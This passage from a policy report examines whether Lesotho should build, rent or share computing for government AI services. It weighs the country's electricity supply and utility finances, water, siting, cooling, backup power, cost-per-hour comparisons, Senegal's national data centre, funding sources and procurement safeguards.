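The price LEC would charge is less certain. GlobalPetrolPrices' *Lesotho electricity prices* puts household prices at about 65 per cent of the world average and business prices at only 14 per cent, though the business figure probably leaves out the separate charge that large customers pay for their highest demand. LENA's *LEC Tariff Increase Shock Retail Stores as Well* reported a 9.6 per cent rise in both the energy and the maximum-demand tariffs in 2024. A human rights group then asked the High Court to cancel the increase and order refunds, according to Mokhopi's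 *Court reserves judgment in LEC tariff case*.

### How reliable the supply is

According to the compact, load-shedding (planned power cuts) occurs only in Qacha's Nek and Mokhotlong, two mountain districts that the main grid does not reach. South Africa's supply has also become steadier. Eskom expected no load-shedding from April to August 2026 and a surplus of about 6,000 MW at the winter peak, according to Press Portal's *Eskom Reports Lower April Energy Availability Amid Increased Planned Maintenance* (2026). That surplus is nearly 30 times Lesotho's record demand.

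Local equipment is less reliable. Kubere (2024) describes how a fault at the Mabote substation, which receives the main line from South Africa, cut power to central and northern Maseru. LEC also had to import more electricity when one generating unit at 'Muela broke down.

The whole station sometimes has to stop so that engineers can drain and inspect the tunnels that feed it. It produced nothing in October and November 2012. The LHDA's records are blank from October 2024 to April 2025. In March 2025, AllAfrica reported that LEC was importing all its power and that an audit had found the company unable to pay for electricity. When water flowed again, two of the three turbines restarted first, according to Hydro4Africa.

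LEC's finances are therefore as much of a risk to a data centre as its equipment, since even an excellent connection depends on the utility being able to pay Eskom. Tankiso Phapano, the energy ministry's principal secretary, alleged in May 2026 that weak controls had cost LEC more than 1 billion maloti in three years. He also blamed LEC's incomplete records for the regulator's repeated failure to approve higher tariffs (Mpesi, 2026, *LEC loses M1 billion in three years*).

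More generating capacity is planned or under way, most of it solar. The compact lists two larger projects as ongoing: a 50 MW extension of Ramarothole with a 7 MWh battery, due in 2027, and a 1.1 MW hydropower plant at Katse, due in 2026. In August 2026 Matekane also launched a solar-hybrid scheme in the mountain town of Semonkong. It will cost 78 million maloti and benefit 100 families, according to *M78 million power boost for Semonkong* (Motšoeneng, 2026). Developers plan another 64 MW of solar by 2027 and 60 MW of wind by 2028. Solar panels would reduce daytime electricity imports but do little on July evenings, when people heat their homes, unless Lesotho also builds the large batteries in the plan.

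### The pitch in Dubai

In a speech at the World Governments Summit on 4 February 2026, Matekane offered Lesotho to investors as a site for data centres. He argued that abundant water and cool weather made it the best place for them, and promised "dispatchable green power", meaning renewable electricity that operators can turn up when customers need it. Mosima reported his claim that existing and planned hydropower could together exceed 1,000 MW. In *Matekane urges partnerships for sustainable growth*, Owolabi (2026) described the same figure as an aim for hydropower and solar combined.

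According to the compact, Lesotho's entire hydropower potential is about 450 MW. Existing capacity plus every new power plant with a completion date in the compact would total about 540 MW, and the last of those plants would be completed in 2036. Passing 1,000 MW therefore depends on floating solar panels that are still under study or on Kobong, Convalt's hydropower and data centre project.

Press reports describe Kobong as a 1,200 MW hydropower project, but the Government of Lesotho lists it as pumped storage. Such a plant uses electricity to pump water uphill when power is plentiful, then releases it through turbines when power is scarce, returning roughly four-fifths of the electricity it used. If Kobong is pumped storage, the 1,200 MW would be the maximum rate at which it could deliver energy already generated elsewhere. *Lesotho's Mountain Gamble* mentions 4.6 GW of solar panels in the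 project, which could supply that energy. At typical output, they would average about 1,000 MW over the year.

If Convalt builds all of this, Matekane's figure will look small. But Convalt has only a memorandum so far and has never completed a project of this size (bne IntelliNews, *Lesotho signs $6.2bn hydropower and AI project*, 2026). The feasibility study will take about a year, and water-use plans will follow (Mokotjo, *Minister may benefit from Lesotho’s R100-billion AI and hydropower deal*, 2026). Until at least the end of the decade, investors who accept the Dubai invitation would connect to a grid that relies on Eskom, which gets much of its electricity from coal.

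### Where the water goes

Lesotho and South Africa established the Lesotho Highlands Water Project by treaty in 1986. Dams at Katse and Mohale store water in the mountains. The water runs downhill through a tunnel to 'Muela, where it turns turbines, then continues through a second tunnel to the Ash River in South Africa, which carries it towards the cities around Johannesburg. South Africa pays royalties for the water. The first phase can deliver about 780 million cubic metres a year.

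The arrangement ties Lesotho's main source of electricity to its water exports. 'Muela generates power when water flows to South Africa, so a tunnel closure stops both generation and exports. A third large dam, Polihali, will increase the flow. It was half built in July 2026 and should start to fill in the 2027/28 rainy season, according to International Water Power's *Polihali Dam reaches 50% completion as LHWP Phase II advances* (2026).

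Within Lesotho, the difficulty is getting water to people. Most Basotho live in the western lowlands, far from the big reservoirs, and many villages beside the reservoirs have gained little from them. In October 2026, Mohlomi Moleko, the natural resources minister, told the LHDA to match its engineering with real improvements for the communities affected by the project (Motšoeneng, 2026, *Moleko challenges LHDA to drive meaningful social development*). A data centre with reliable piped water next to a village without it would cause resentment, even if the centre used little water.

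Drought affects both water and power, but the reservoirs soften the effect because they store more than a year's deliveries. 'Muela's output fell by only 5 per cent in 2016, after a severe drought began in 2015. It did worse after another drought in 2019, producing 426 GWh in 2020 compared with 531 GWh in 2021. Low reservoirs are a likely reason, since they reduce the amount of water and the pressure behind it.

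El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific Ocean, could bring below-average rain in the 2026/27 rainy season, although environment minister Thabo Mofosi stressed that this does not make a drought certain (Motšoeneng, 2026, *Mofosi allays El Niño fears*). A region-wide drought would strain towns that draw on rivers and small dams well before Katse Dam ran low.

### Two ratios and a worked example

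Engineers judge a data centre's use of electricity and water with two ratios:

- power usage effectiveness (PUE) = total energy the site uses ÷ energy its computers use
- water usage effectiveness (WUE) = litres of water the site uses ÷ kilowatt-hours its computers use

A PUE of 1.0 would mean that no electricity went to cooling, lighting or electrical losses. At 1.4, the site needs another 0.4 kilowatt-hours for every kilowatt-hour that reaches the computers.

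Suppose that the computers in a data centre draw a constant 1 MW, which engineers call its IT load. That would be enough for roughly 700 accelerators, far more than the public services in the earlier examples need. With a PUE of 1.4 and a WUE of 1.8 litres per kilowatt-hour:

- 1 MW × 1.4 × 8,760 hours = 12,264 megawatt-hours, or about 12.3 GWh a year
- 1,000 kilowatts × 8,760 hours × 1.8 litres = about 15.8 million litres a year

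| | 1 MW of IT load | 10 MW of IT load |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity a year | 12.3 GWh | 123 GWh |
| Share of national use in 2023 | 1.4% | 13.9% |
| Share of record peak demand | 0.7% | 6.7% |
| Cost at the import price | $1.4 million | $14 million |
| Water a year | 15.8 million litres | 158 million litres |
| Compared with deliveries to South Africa of 780 million cubic metres | 0.002% | 0.02% |
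| People that water could supply at 50 litres a day | About 860 | About 8,600 |

Electricity is a much tighter limit than water. The smaller site would be an ordinary industrial customer. The larger one would use the equivalent of a quarter of 'Muela's output, and because it would run on imports, it would also raise the national electricity import bill by about a quarter. It would use very little water compared with the export scheme. In Maseru, which gets its water mainly from the Metolong Dam, it would need about 0.6 per cent of the roughly 75 million litres a day that the dam's treatment works can produce. The city could manage that in a normal year, but it would be difficult during rationing.

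Both ratios can mislead. Idle computers still draw power, which counts as IT energy, so a half-used data centre can report a good PUE while wasting much of its electricity. WUE usually leaves out the water that power stations use. Designers can also improve one ratio by worsening the other, since evaporating water is a cheap way to save electricity. A government that publishes only its PUE may be hiding heavy water use for cooling, so it should publish both ratios, based on a full year of meter readings, along with how heavily the computers were used.

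### Choosing a site

Maseru has the staff, the main connection to South Africa and the ministries that would use the machines. It also has the substation whose fault cut power to half the city. A site in the northern district of Butha-Buthe would be close to 'Muela and to a second, smaller line from South Africa, but further from most technicians.

The high mountains are cooler but harder to supply. The main grid does not reach Mokhotlong. *Lesotho's Mountain Gamble* places the Kobong project there, but Newsday places it in Leribe. Winter snow can close the roads that would carry spare parts and diesel.

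High altitude also makes equipment harder to cool. At 2,200 metres, the altitude of Mokhotlong town, air is about 20 per cent thinner than at sea level, so fans have to move more of it to carry away the same heat. Manufacturers typically lower the maximum air temperature they allow for their equipment by 1°C for every 300 metres above 900 metres. Moving equipment from Maseru, at about 1,600 metres, to Mokhotlong would put it in air roughly 4°C cooler but lower its temperature limit by 2°C, leaving a net gain of about 2°C.

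The grid limits the size of any of these sites. The Government of Lesotho acknowledges that the main line from South Africa sometimes overheats, and plans a stronger one for December 2028. According to the same document, officials were still looking for money for the new line's feasibility study, so plans for a large data centre should not rely on that date.

### Cooling with or without water

In talks with Dubai Chambers, a business group, ICT minister Moorosi presented Lesotho's water as a key advantage for cooling data centres, according to the Government of Lesotho's *Lesotho Courts Data Centres and Multi-Sector Investment at Dubai Talks*. The talks probably took place around 18 August 2026, the date of the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Dubai Chambers Officials Meet Prime Minister of Lesotho* (2026). That same week, Majara, the deputy prime minister, asked the Maseru workshop to treat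 water as a constraint.

Lesotho's cool air is a better selling point than its water. Racks of modern accelerators give off so much heat that many designs pump liquid past the chips. The liquid can be fairly warm and still cool them, so in a cool country outdoor radiators with fans can chill it for most of the year. It circulates in a closed loop, so the site needs very little new water. Blowing outside air straight through the building is cheaper for ordinary servers, but dust and dry winter air can damage equipment. The WUE of 1.8 in the example implies evaporative cooling, which suits hot and dry places better.

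Cooling without evaporating water usually takes more electricity. If it raised the PUE of the 1 MW site from 1.3 to 1.4, the extra 876 megawatt-hours would cost about $100,000 a year at the import price and save 15.8 million litres of water, or about $6.30 for each cubic metre, which is expensive. In Lesotho's climate the increase in electricity use would probably be smaller, and the site could keep running through a drought without competing for Maseru's tap water. For a government data centre, these benefits are probably worth the extra cost.

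### Backup power and network routes

Batteries take over within milliseconds when the grid fails and typically last for a few minutes, long enough for diesel generators to start. The 1 MW site would then burn about 9,000 litres of diesel a day, and the 10 MW site about 90,000, enough to fill three road tankers. An operator that wants to keep running through a two-day fault therefore needs either large tanks or suppliers that can deliver in the snow. It also needs to buy fuel quickly, which government offices in Lesotho have found hard.

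Larger batteries could replace some of that diesel. The battery planned for Ramarothole could run the smaller site for five hours or the larger one for half an hour. A site could also do less during an emergency, for example by keeping the hospital and payment systems running but pausing any AI training until the power returns.

The main danger for network connections is dependence on a single cable. Contracts with two companies are of little use if both rent space in the same trench through South Africa. A sound design would have cables leaving through two border crossings far apart, such as Maseru and Maputsoe, and continuing to undersea cables on different coasts. The operator should ask for maps of the routes and disconnect one route as a test. A satellite link can carry urgent messages and let engineers control the machines, but it can't carry the traffic of a busy data centre.

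### A steady customer or a competitor

Supporters of a large data centre can argue that it would help pay for new power stations. Banks lend to a solar or hydropower developer when a reliable buyer has promised to take the electricity for many years. LEC is not a reliable buyer because it sells power below cost, and the compact warns that big projects may need government guarantees that Lesotho would struggle to give. The compact proposes letting private producers sell directly to large "anchor" customers. A data centre suits that role because it uses nearly the same amount of electricity day and night, all year.

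The argument is much stronger for a private operator with reliable foreign customers than for a state facility. The Government of Lesotho admits that LEC has found it very difficult to collect payment from government-related institutions. A ministry's data centre could become another customer that LEC struggles to collect from, and no bank would lend against the bills LEC sends it.

Steady demand is also a poor match for solar power, the kind Lesotho is adding fastest. The 50 MW extension of Ramarothole would probably produce around 100 GWh a year, all of it in daylight, while the 10 MW site would use 123 GWh. At night the site would import power, as other users do, unless its developer also paid for storage or wind.

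Nearly half of all households have no electricity. The 10 MW site would use enough for more than 120,000 homes, at 1,000 kilowatt-hours each a year, but cancelling it would not connect any of the households that go without. Energy is available as long as Eskom has power to sell, but these households lack wires, small solar systems and money for the connection.

The competition is over prices, line capacity on winter evenings and the attention of a troubled utility. If LEC sold power to the 10 MW site at one US cent per kilowatt-hour below its own cost, it would lose $1.2 million a year, which households or taxpayers would have to cover. The government could prevent this with a contract that charges the site the full cost of imports and any new lines, and obliges it to cut its demand when the grid is under strain. It could also require the operator to bring new generation into service before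 each expansion. Citizens would need to see the tariff and those conditions before construction starts, because LEC would have little power to change them afterwards.

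## Choosing whether to build, rent or share computing

About ten accelerators would run the farming chatbot and the office assistant, and Lesotho's grid could easily power them. The government still has to decide who should own them. It can build a data centre, buy capacity in a private one, rent machines abroad, share a facility with its neighbours, or combine these options.

### The planned data centre and the existing ones

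The Data Centre Blueprint is still a study, and the government does not appear to have announced a size, site, price or operator for the centre. The technical part of the study should determine how many machines the centre will hold, the environmental part where its power and cooling will come from, the institutional part who will own and operate it, and the financial part who will pay for it. Renting computing would change all four answers, so the study ought to compare the cost of renting with the cost of building.

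According to the Government of Lesotho, Richard Ramoeletsi, who was acting foreign minister in August, told the Maseru workshop that the strategy and the study would help align policy on energy transmission, the environment, education and foreign affairs. Choosing a lender or supplier for a data centre is partly a diplomatic decision, because most of them come from countries that compete for influence in Africa.

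Lesotho already has government data centres. The Government of Lesotho's *Comms Minister Tours Mohale’s Hoek Data Centre* describes a visit by an earlier communications minister, Thesele Maseribane, to a nearly ready site in the south of the country. It was to hold government data alongside a site at the finance ministry in Maseru, and to take over if that site failed. The project's coordinator, Khiba Masiu, called it a tier III centre, which on the industry's four-level scale means engineers can service any part of the power or cooling system without switching off the computers. The centre could not open yet because it lacked a power station.

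The building was part of an e-government project whose first phase ran from October 2014 to October 2021, according to the Government of Lesotho. In October 2019 the African Development Bank approved a $14.2 million loan for the second phase, according to *Kingdom of Lesotho*, an entry in Early Warning System's database of development bank projects. The ministry's ICT department also manages the state's servers, email and data network, so the country has some people who can run ordinary machines.

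The new study should therefore start by reporting whether the Mohale's Hoek site works as planned and how much of it is empty. Ten accelerators fit in two servers. Each server might draw 10 to 15 kilowatts, more than many older server cabinets can power and cool, so the site might need new wiring and cooling, which would still cost far less than a new building.

### Four options compared

The entries in this table are judgements, because no supplier's offer to Lesotho is public.

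| | Cost | Control of data | Speed | Skills | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State data centre | High and mostly fixed | Strongest on paper | Two years or more | Engineers on call day and night | Hard, because a specialised building has few buyers |
| Private centre with the state as customer | Fees, often with a minimum purchase | Set by contract | 2029 at the earliest for Kobong | Contract managers and people to run the services | Depends on the length of the contract |
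| Rented foreign cloud | By the hour or by the token | Set by contract and foreign law | Days | People to run the services | Easy if the software can move |
| Shared regional facility | Fixed costs split between countries | Set by an agreement between governments | Years to build, less to buy jointly | One team for several countries | Slow, because partners must agree |

Kobong, a hydropower and data centre project, is the private option that Lesotho has publicly pursued. O'Grady reports in *Lesotho secures major data centre and hydropower deal* that Convalt says it will pay for the first feasibility studies and aims to start construction in 2029. Public services that start in 2027 will therefore need computing from another source at first. *Lesotho's Mountain Gamble* notes that Convalt's largest finished project is an 8-megawatt plant in India. The hydropower part of Kobong alone would be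 150 times that size.

A private developer may also ask the state to promise purchases in advance, because this helps the developer borrow. If the government agreed to pay for 100 accelerators at $3 an hour, used or not, it would owe $2.6 million a year. If ministries kept only ten of them busy, each hour used would cost $30.

Rented computing is available much closer than Europe or America. *Local AI cloud project puts over 400 Nvidia GPUs to work* (Moyo, 2026) reports that three companies announced in August 2026 that they were setting up an AI cloud in South Africa with more than 400 Nvidia accelerators. Digital Parks Africa houses the machines, Ecoblox installs them, and Stratos Lab sells the computing. *SA gets a 400-GPU AI cloud* (Goldstuck, 2026) presents the project as a way for African companies to run demanding AI systems without going overseas. The chatbot would need nine of these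 accelerators, about 2 per cent of the total, or fewer, because they are much faster than the ones in the original estimate.

The companies expect 7.2 exaflops, or 7.2 billion billion calculations a second. That is about 18 petaflops per chip, which appears to be Nvidia's figure for its lowest-precision arithmetic under ideal conditions. A more useful measure for a buyer would be how many Sesotho questions the cloud can answer per minute.

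Pricing a contract with a South African supplier in rand would also protect Lesotho's budget from swings in the dollar, because the loti is fixed at one to one with the rand. Microsoft and Amazon run data centres in South Africa too, but American courts can order American companies to hand over data they control abroad. Lesotho's Data Protection Act allows processing abroad under a suitable contract, and the ministry would have to decide which records it is willing to expose to a foreign court.

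Countries can share computing by building it together or by buying it together. At a session recorded in the Internet Governance Forum's *Bridging the Compute Divide* (2025), a speaker proposed an alliance for AI modelled on Gavi, which has bought vaccines for poorer countries since 2000. One group would raise and account for the money, a second would specify what to buy, and a third would decide how to distribute the purchases. The speaker argued that a country needs access to computing but does not have to own it.

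Buying computing jointly with other countries suits Lesotho better than building a shared data centre. Five countries that each need ten accelerators could negotiate one contract for 50, but they would argue over which of them should host a data centre. Sharing machines would save less than it appears to, because Southern African countries are in nearly the same time zone and their farmers would tend to ask questions at the same hours.

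### When owning is cheaper

An accelerator costs its owner nearly the same whether it works or stands idle, so the owner's cost for each useful hour depends on utilisation:

cost per used hour = yearly cost ÷ (8,760 × utilisation)

Suppose an accelerator costs $18,000 a year in total. If it runs all the time, each hour costs $2.05 ($18,000 ÷ 8,760). At 20 per cent utilisation, each used hour costs $10.27. If the government can rent a similar chip for $3 an hour, and only for the hours it needs, owning is cheaper only when utilisation is above about 68 per cent ($18,000 ÷ (8,760 × $3)). The nine accelerators in the chatbot example, at 11 per cent utilisation, would each cost almost $19 per used hour.

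Both prices are illustrative, and rents vary with the chip, the length of the contract and market conditions. Before deciding, the government should replace them with dated quotes from at least two suppliers, because the rent could change the answer. If the rent were $2, owning would cost more than renting even at full use, but at $4 owning would cost less once use exceeded 51 per cent.

The $18,000 also depends on how many accelerators the site has. If each accelerator, with its share of the server and repairs, costs $40,000 and lasts four years, that comes to $10,000 a year. Electricity at the import price adds about $2,000. The remaining $6,000 is a share of the site's fixed costs, such as night staff, guards and generators. If those costs total $300,000 a year, the site needs 50 accelerators to bring the share down to $6,000.

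| Accelerators at the site | Yearly cost of each | Cost per hour at full use | Utilisation above which owning beats a $3 rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | $45,300 | $5.18 | None |
| 50 | $18,000 | $2.05 | 68% |
| 400 | $12,750 | $1.46 | 49% |

On these figures, a site with fewer than about 21 accelerators can never be cheaper than renting. Even free electricity would not change this, because it would cut the yearly cost of each machine by only $2,000. This weakens the argument that Lesotho should own computers because it has hydropower.

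Even if it rented, the government would pay for some idle time, because a service that must answer at any hour cannot switch off all its machines. The next table compares ways to run the farming chatbot for a year, using the same assumed costs.

| Arrangement | Cost a year |
|---|---|
| Nine accelerators in a new government site | $408,000 |
| Nine rented accelerators, kept on all year | $237,000 |
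| Three rented all year, and six more for the six busiest hours of each day | $118,000 |
| Nine accelerators in an existing government site with spare room and staff | $108,000 |
| A supplier's model at an assumed $1 per million tokens | $78,000 |

Paying by the token is cheapest because the supplier serves other customers during the idle hours. Stanford's AI Index recorded a price of 7 cents per million tokens in October 2024 for an older level of ability. At that price the bill would be under $6,000, although a model of that level might be too weak in Sesotho. The existing site and the rented machines are close enough in cost that a small change in prices could reverse their order. The new building is clearly the most expensive option, and its owner would also bear the risk that better chips made the machines obsolete before the four years ended.

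A government can make fuller use of its computers by lending spare hours to universities or selling them to companies. It should count income from sales only after customers have signed contracts.

### Senegal's national data centre

Senegal chose to build, and opened a national data centre in June 2021 at Diamniadio, a new town near Dakar. The centre cost about 46 billion CFA francs, or roughly $80 million. A Chinese loan financed it, and the Chinese company Huawei supplied the technology. Macky Sall, then president, ordered the government to move its data and digital platforms there, including those on foreign servers. A state company, Sénégal Numérique, runs the centre.

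Many public data centres fail because each ministry prefers to keep its own servers, a problem that Sall's order dealt with. Lesotho would need a similar order, as well as staff to move the systems. Otherwise it would pay for both the new centre and the old server rooms.

The order could fill the Diamniadio centre with records and websites, but that would not mean there is demand for AI. Senegal planned the centre before the recent rise in AI use, mainly for storage and government platforms. The example is therefore better evidence about hosting a state's records than about owning AI accelerators.

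Senegal also has far more people than Lesotho. Its centre cost less than $5 for each of its roughly 18 million people, but the same centre would cost about $35 per person in Lesotho. If Lesotho borrowed $80 million on generous terms, at 2 per cent over 20 years, it would repay about $4.9 million a year before paying for power or staff. For the same money, it could rent more than 180 accelerators around the clock at $3 an hour each. A smaller centre would cost less, but many of its fixed costs would not shrink with the population.

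Senegalese experts came to the August workshop, so Lesotho is well placed to ask how many of the cabinets are in use, what ministries pay, how much the maintenance contract costs each year, and whether another company could take it over. These details would be more useful for the Data Centre Blueprint than a tour of the building, and opening speeches rarely include them.

### Who might pay

The strategy started without a budget, so the first funder to make an offer could strongly influence what Lesotho builds. Development banks are the most established source of funding. The African Development Bank has lent for this kind of infrastructure in Lesotho before, and development banks normally require competitive tenders. They also find it easier to finance a building or equipment than ten years of rent, which can lead a government to favour owning even when renting is cheaper.

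UN money is less certain. In February 2026 Secretary-General António Guterres called for a $3 billion global fund to help developing countries with skills, data and affordable computing (Global Issues, *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund*, 2026). His report A/80/817 proposes a fund for AI capacity, and The Eastleigh Voice's *UN chief António Guterres calls for Global AI Fund* reports that he urged governments to support wider access to computing power. Lesotho cannot include money from a proposed fund in a cost table. If the fund opens, a priced plan for shared or rented computing would be a good first application, because it could start small.

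The ICT ministry hopes that membership of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai will bring access to computing resources, according to the Government of Lesotho's *Lesotho Advances Its Voice in Global AI Governance*. The ministry does not say how much computing, at what price or on whose machines. Free hours on a Chinese cloud could help test Sesotho models on public text. Patient files there would need the same contract and safeguards as anywhere else.

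G42 and Microsoft, which both had staff on the programme for the New York launch, are business partners. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in 2024 and took a seat on its board, and soon afterwards the companies announced a joint $1 billion data centre project in Kenya. If both made offers to Lesotho, the government should not treat them as independent competitors.

### How suppliers' interests can distort the choice

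Companies that sell data centres know about power, cooling and cost, so it would be foolish to plan one without consulting them. But a company that helps estimate how much computing is needed and then sells it has a conflict of interest. Even without lying, it can make several generous but defensible assumptions that together raise the estimated number of machines tenfold.

A tender can also favour one seller through its specifications. If it asks for a particular chip or a cabinet of unusual power, only one company may be able to win. Free trial credits can have a similar but weaker effect if developers build the service with tools that work only on the provider's cloud. Loans from another country's government often require the borrower to hire that country's companies, so the choice of lender can determine who builds the project before any tender. Governments have commercial interests too,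 and American officials expect Kobong to generate large exports for American manufacturers, according to *Lesotho’s Mountain Gamble*.

Ministers and officials can have private interests too. The headline of Mokotjo's article on Kobong suggested that a minister might benefit from the deal. Although a headline is not proof, this one is a good reason to publish declarations of interest before the larger contracts.

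Several safeguards would make the choice harder to distort:

- Bar any company that helps write the demand estimate or the specification from bidding for the work, along with its affiliates.
- Describe the service in the tender instead of the machine, for example "answer 95 per cent of test questions in Sesotho within five seconds".
- Require at least one rental offer as a comparison with every proposal to build.
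- Compare the full cost over five years, including electricity, repairs, staff, loan repayments and the cost of leaving.
- Refuse minimum purchases above the demand that ministries have already measured.
- Publish the contract, the losing prices and the interests of everyone who scored the bids.

The definition of an affiliate matters because chip makers, cloud companies and AI developers own shares in one another. The first safeguard could be hard for a small country to meet, since it may find few experts who have never worked for a supplier. Lesotho could pay a university, or engineers from Senegal's state company, to review the estimate.

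Whenever the government rents computing, it should test whether it can switch suppliers. It should keep its own copies of the data, the adapted model and the Sesotho test questions, and run the chatbot on a second supplier's machines for one day each year. If switching would take months of rewriting code, the government will find out while it can still negotiate.

Outsiders can look for a few warning signs, such as a loan agreement signed before the demand estimate appears, a feasibility study that compares large, medium and small data centres but leaves out renting, or a forecast of high utilisation with no named customers.

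### How much national control is worth

One reason to build computing inside Lesotho is to depend less on foreign suppliers. Of the 500 largest known AI computing clusters, 75 per cent are in the United States and 15 per cent in China, according to Global Issues' *UN Artificial Intelligence Panel Launches Report Ahead of Global Conference* (2026). Suppliers can raise prices or withdraw a model, and governments can order them to. In 2026 the American government temporarily restricted access to advanced models. A free model downloaded to Lesotho's own machines would keep working under such restrictions.

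The United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025), an earlier report by the Secretary-General, calls it critical for countries to have a minimum of computing and data storage that the public and private sectors can use. It argues that this lets them experiment, adapt models to local needs and gain some autonomy. The argument has some merit, because engineers learn a lot from running real machines, and a university that has to request foreign computing credits before each experiment will run fewer experiments.

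But the minimum in that report is small. The report sorts countries into five tiers of AI maturity. For the lowest two, it suggests that minimal local capacity supplemented by cloud services may be the most workable start, and it mentions national data centres only at the third. Lesotho has a policy and a few scientific computers but no finished strategy, so it falls in one of the lowest two tiers. The United Nations also warns that returns in such countries are often too low to attract enough private investment, which is one reason for Kobong to look for customers abroad.

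The UN's scientific panel on AI described a wider range of options in November 2026. Countries can use existing systems, run or adapt open models, or build their own, according to Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026). The panel found that developers can adapt language models at modest cost using open models, rented computing and carefully chosen local data. It also described narrow systems and adapted open models as a way to achieve "sovereign AI", a phrase politicians often use to mean national data centres.

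The panel's earlier report, from July, gave more weight to location, finding that countries increasingly need computing within their borders, public or private, to keep their autonomy. The two findings can both be right, since a country might adapt its models on rented machines and keep a few of its own for essential services. The Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence (2026) describes its role as relevant to policy but not prescriptive. Ministers could cite the panel for or against building a data centre, but they would still have to work out the costs.

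Lesotho's geography weakens the case for building a data centre to gain control over its computing. A data centre in Maseru would use foreign chips, run largely on electricity from South Africa's Eskom and reach the wider internet through South Africa. In a serious dispute with South Africa, Lesotho would have more urgent concerns than where its AI systems were hosted. Local machines would help more with smaller failures, such as a cut cable or a supplier's bankruptcy. They would not keep attackers out by themselves, as the incidents at the finance system and the central bank in 2023 suggest.

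Spending on a building also leaves less money for other things, such as data. According to Xinhua, the panel found that data and its governance have the highest reuse value but attract the least investment. The $300,000 a year of fixed costs in the example would pay many clerks and interpreters to correct farm records and record spoken Sesotho. The records and recordings would still be useful after the government changed its model, chips and supplier.

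Lesotho can have much of the control that matters without building a data centre. A ministry can hold the encryption keys to its stored files so that a cloud company cannot read them, although ordinary systems must still decrypt the data to process it. It can use a model that no supplier can withdraw. It can also keep the most sensitive records in Lesotho and send out only extracts without names.

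For now, Lesotho could sensibly rent computing for most services and keep one server of eight accelerators at an existing government site for services that must keep working when a cable is cut, such as a hospital's X-ray software. If the site could absorb the fixed costs, the server would cost about $96,000 a year. At 11 per cent utilisation, renting the same useful hours would cost about $23,000, so Lesotho would pay about $73,000 a year extra for protection against cable cuts and practice in running its own hardware. Ministers can reasonably decide that this is worth the money. On the illustrative prices, a larger purchase would make sense once the government had measured enough steady work to keep about 50 accelerators busy more than two-thirds of the time.
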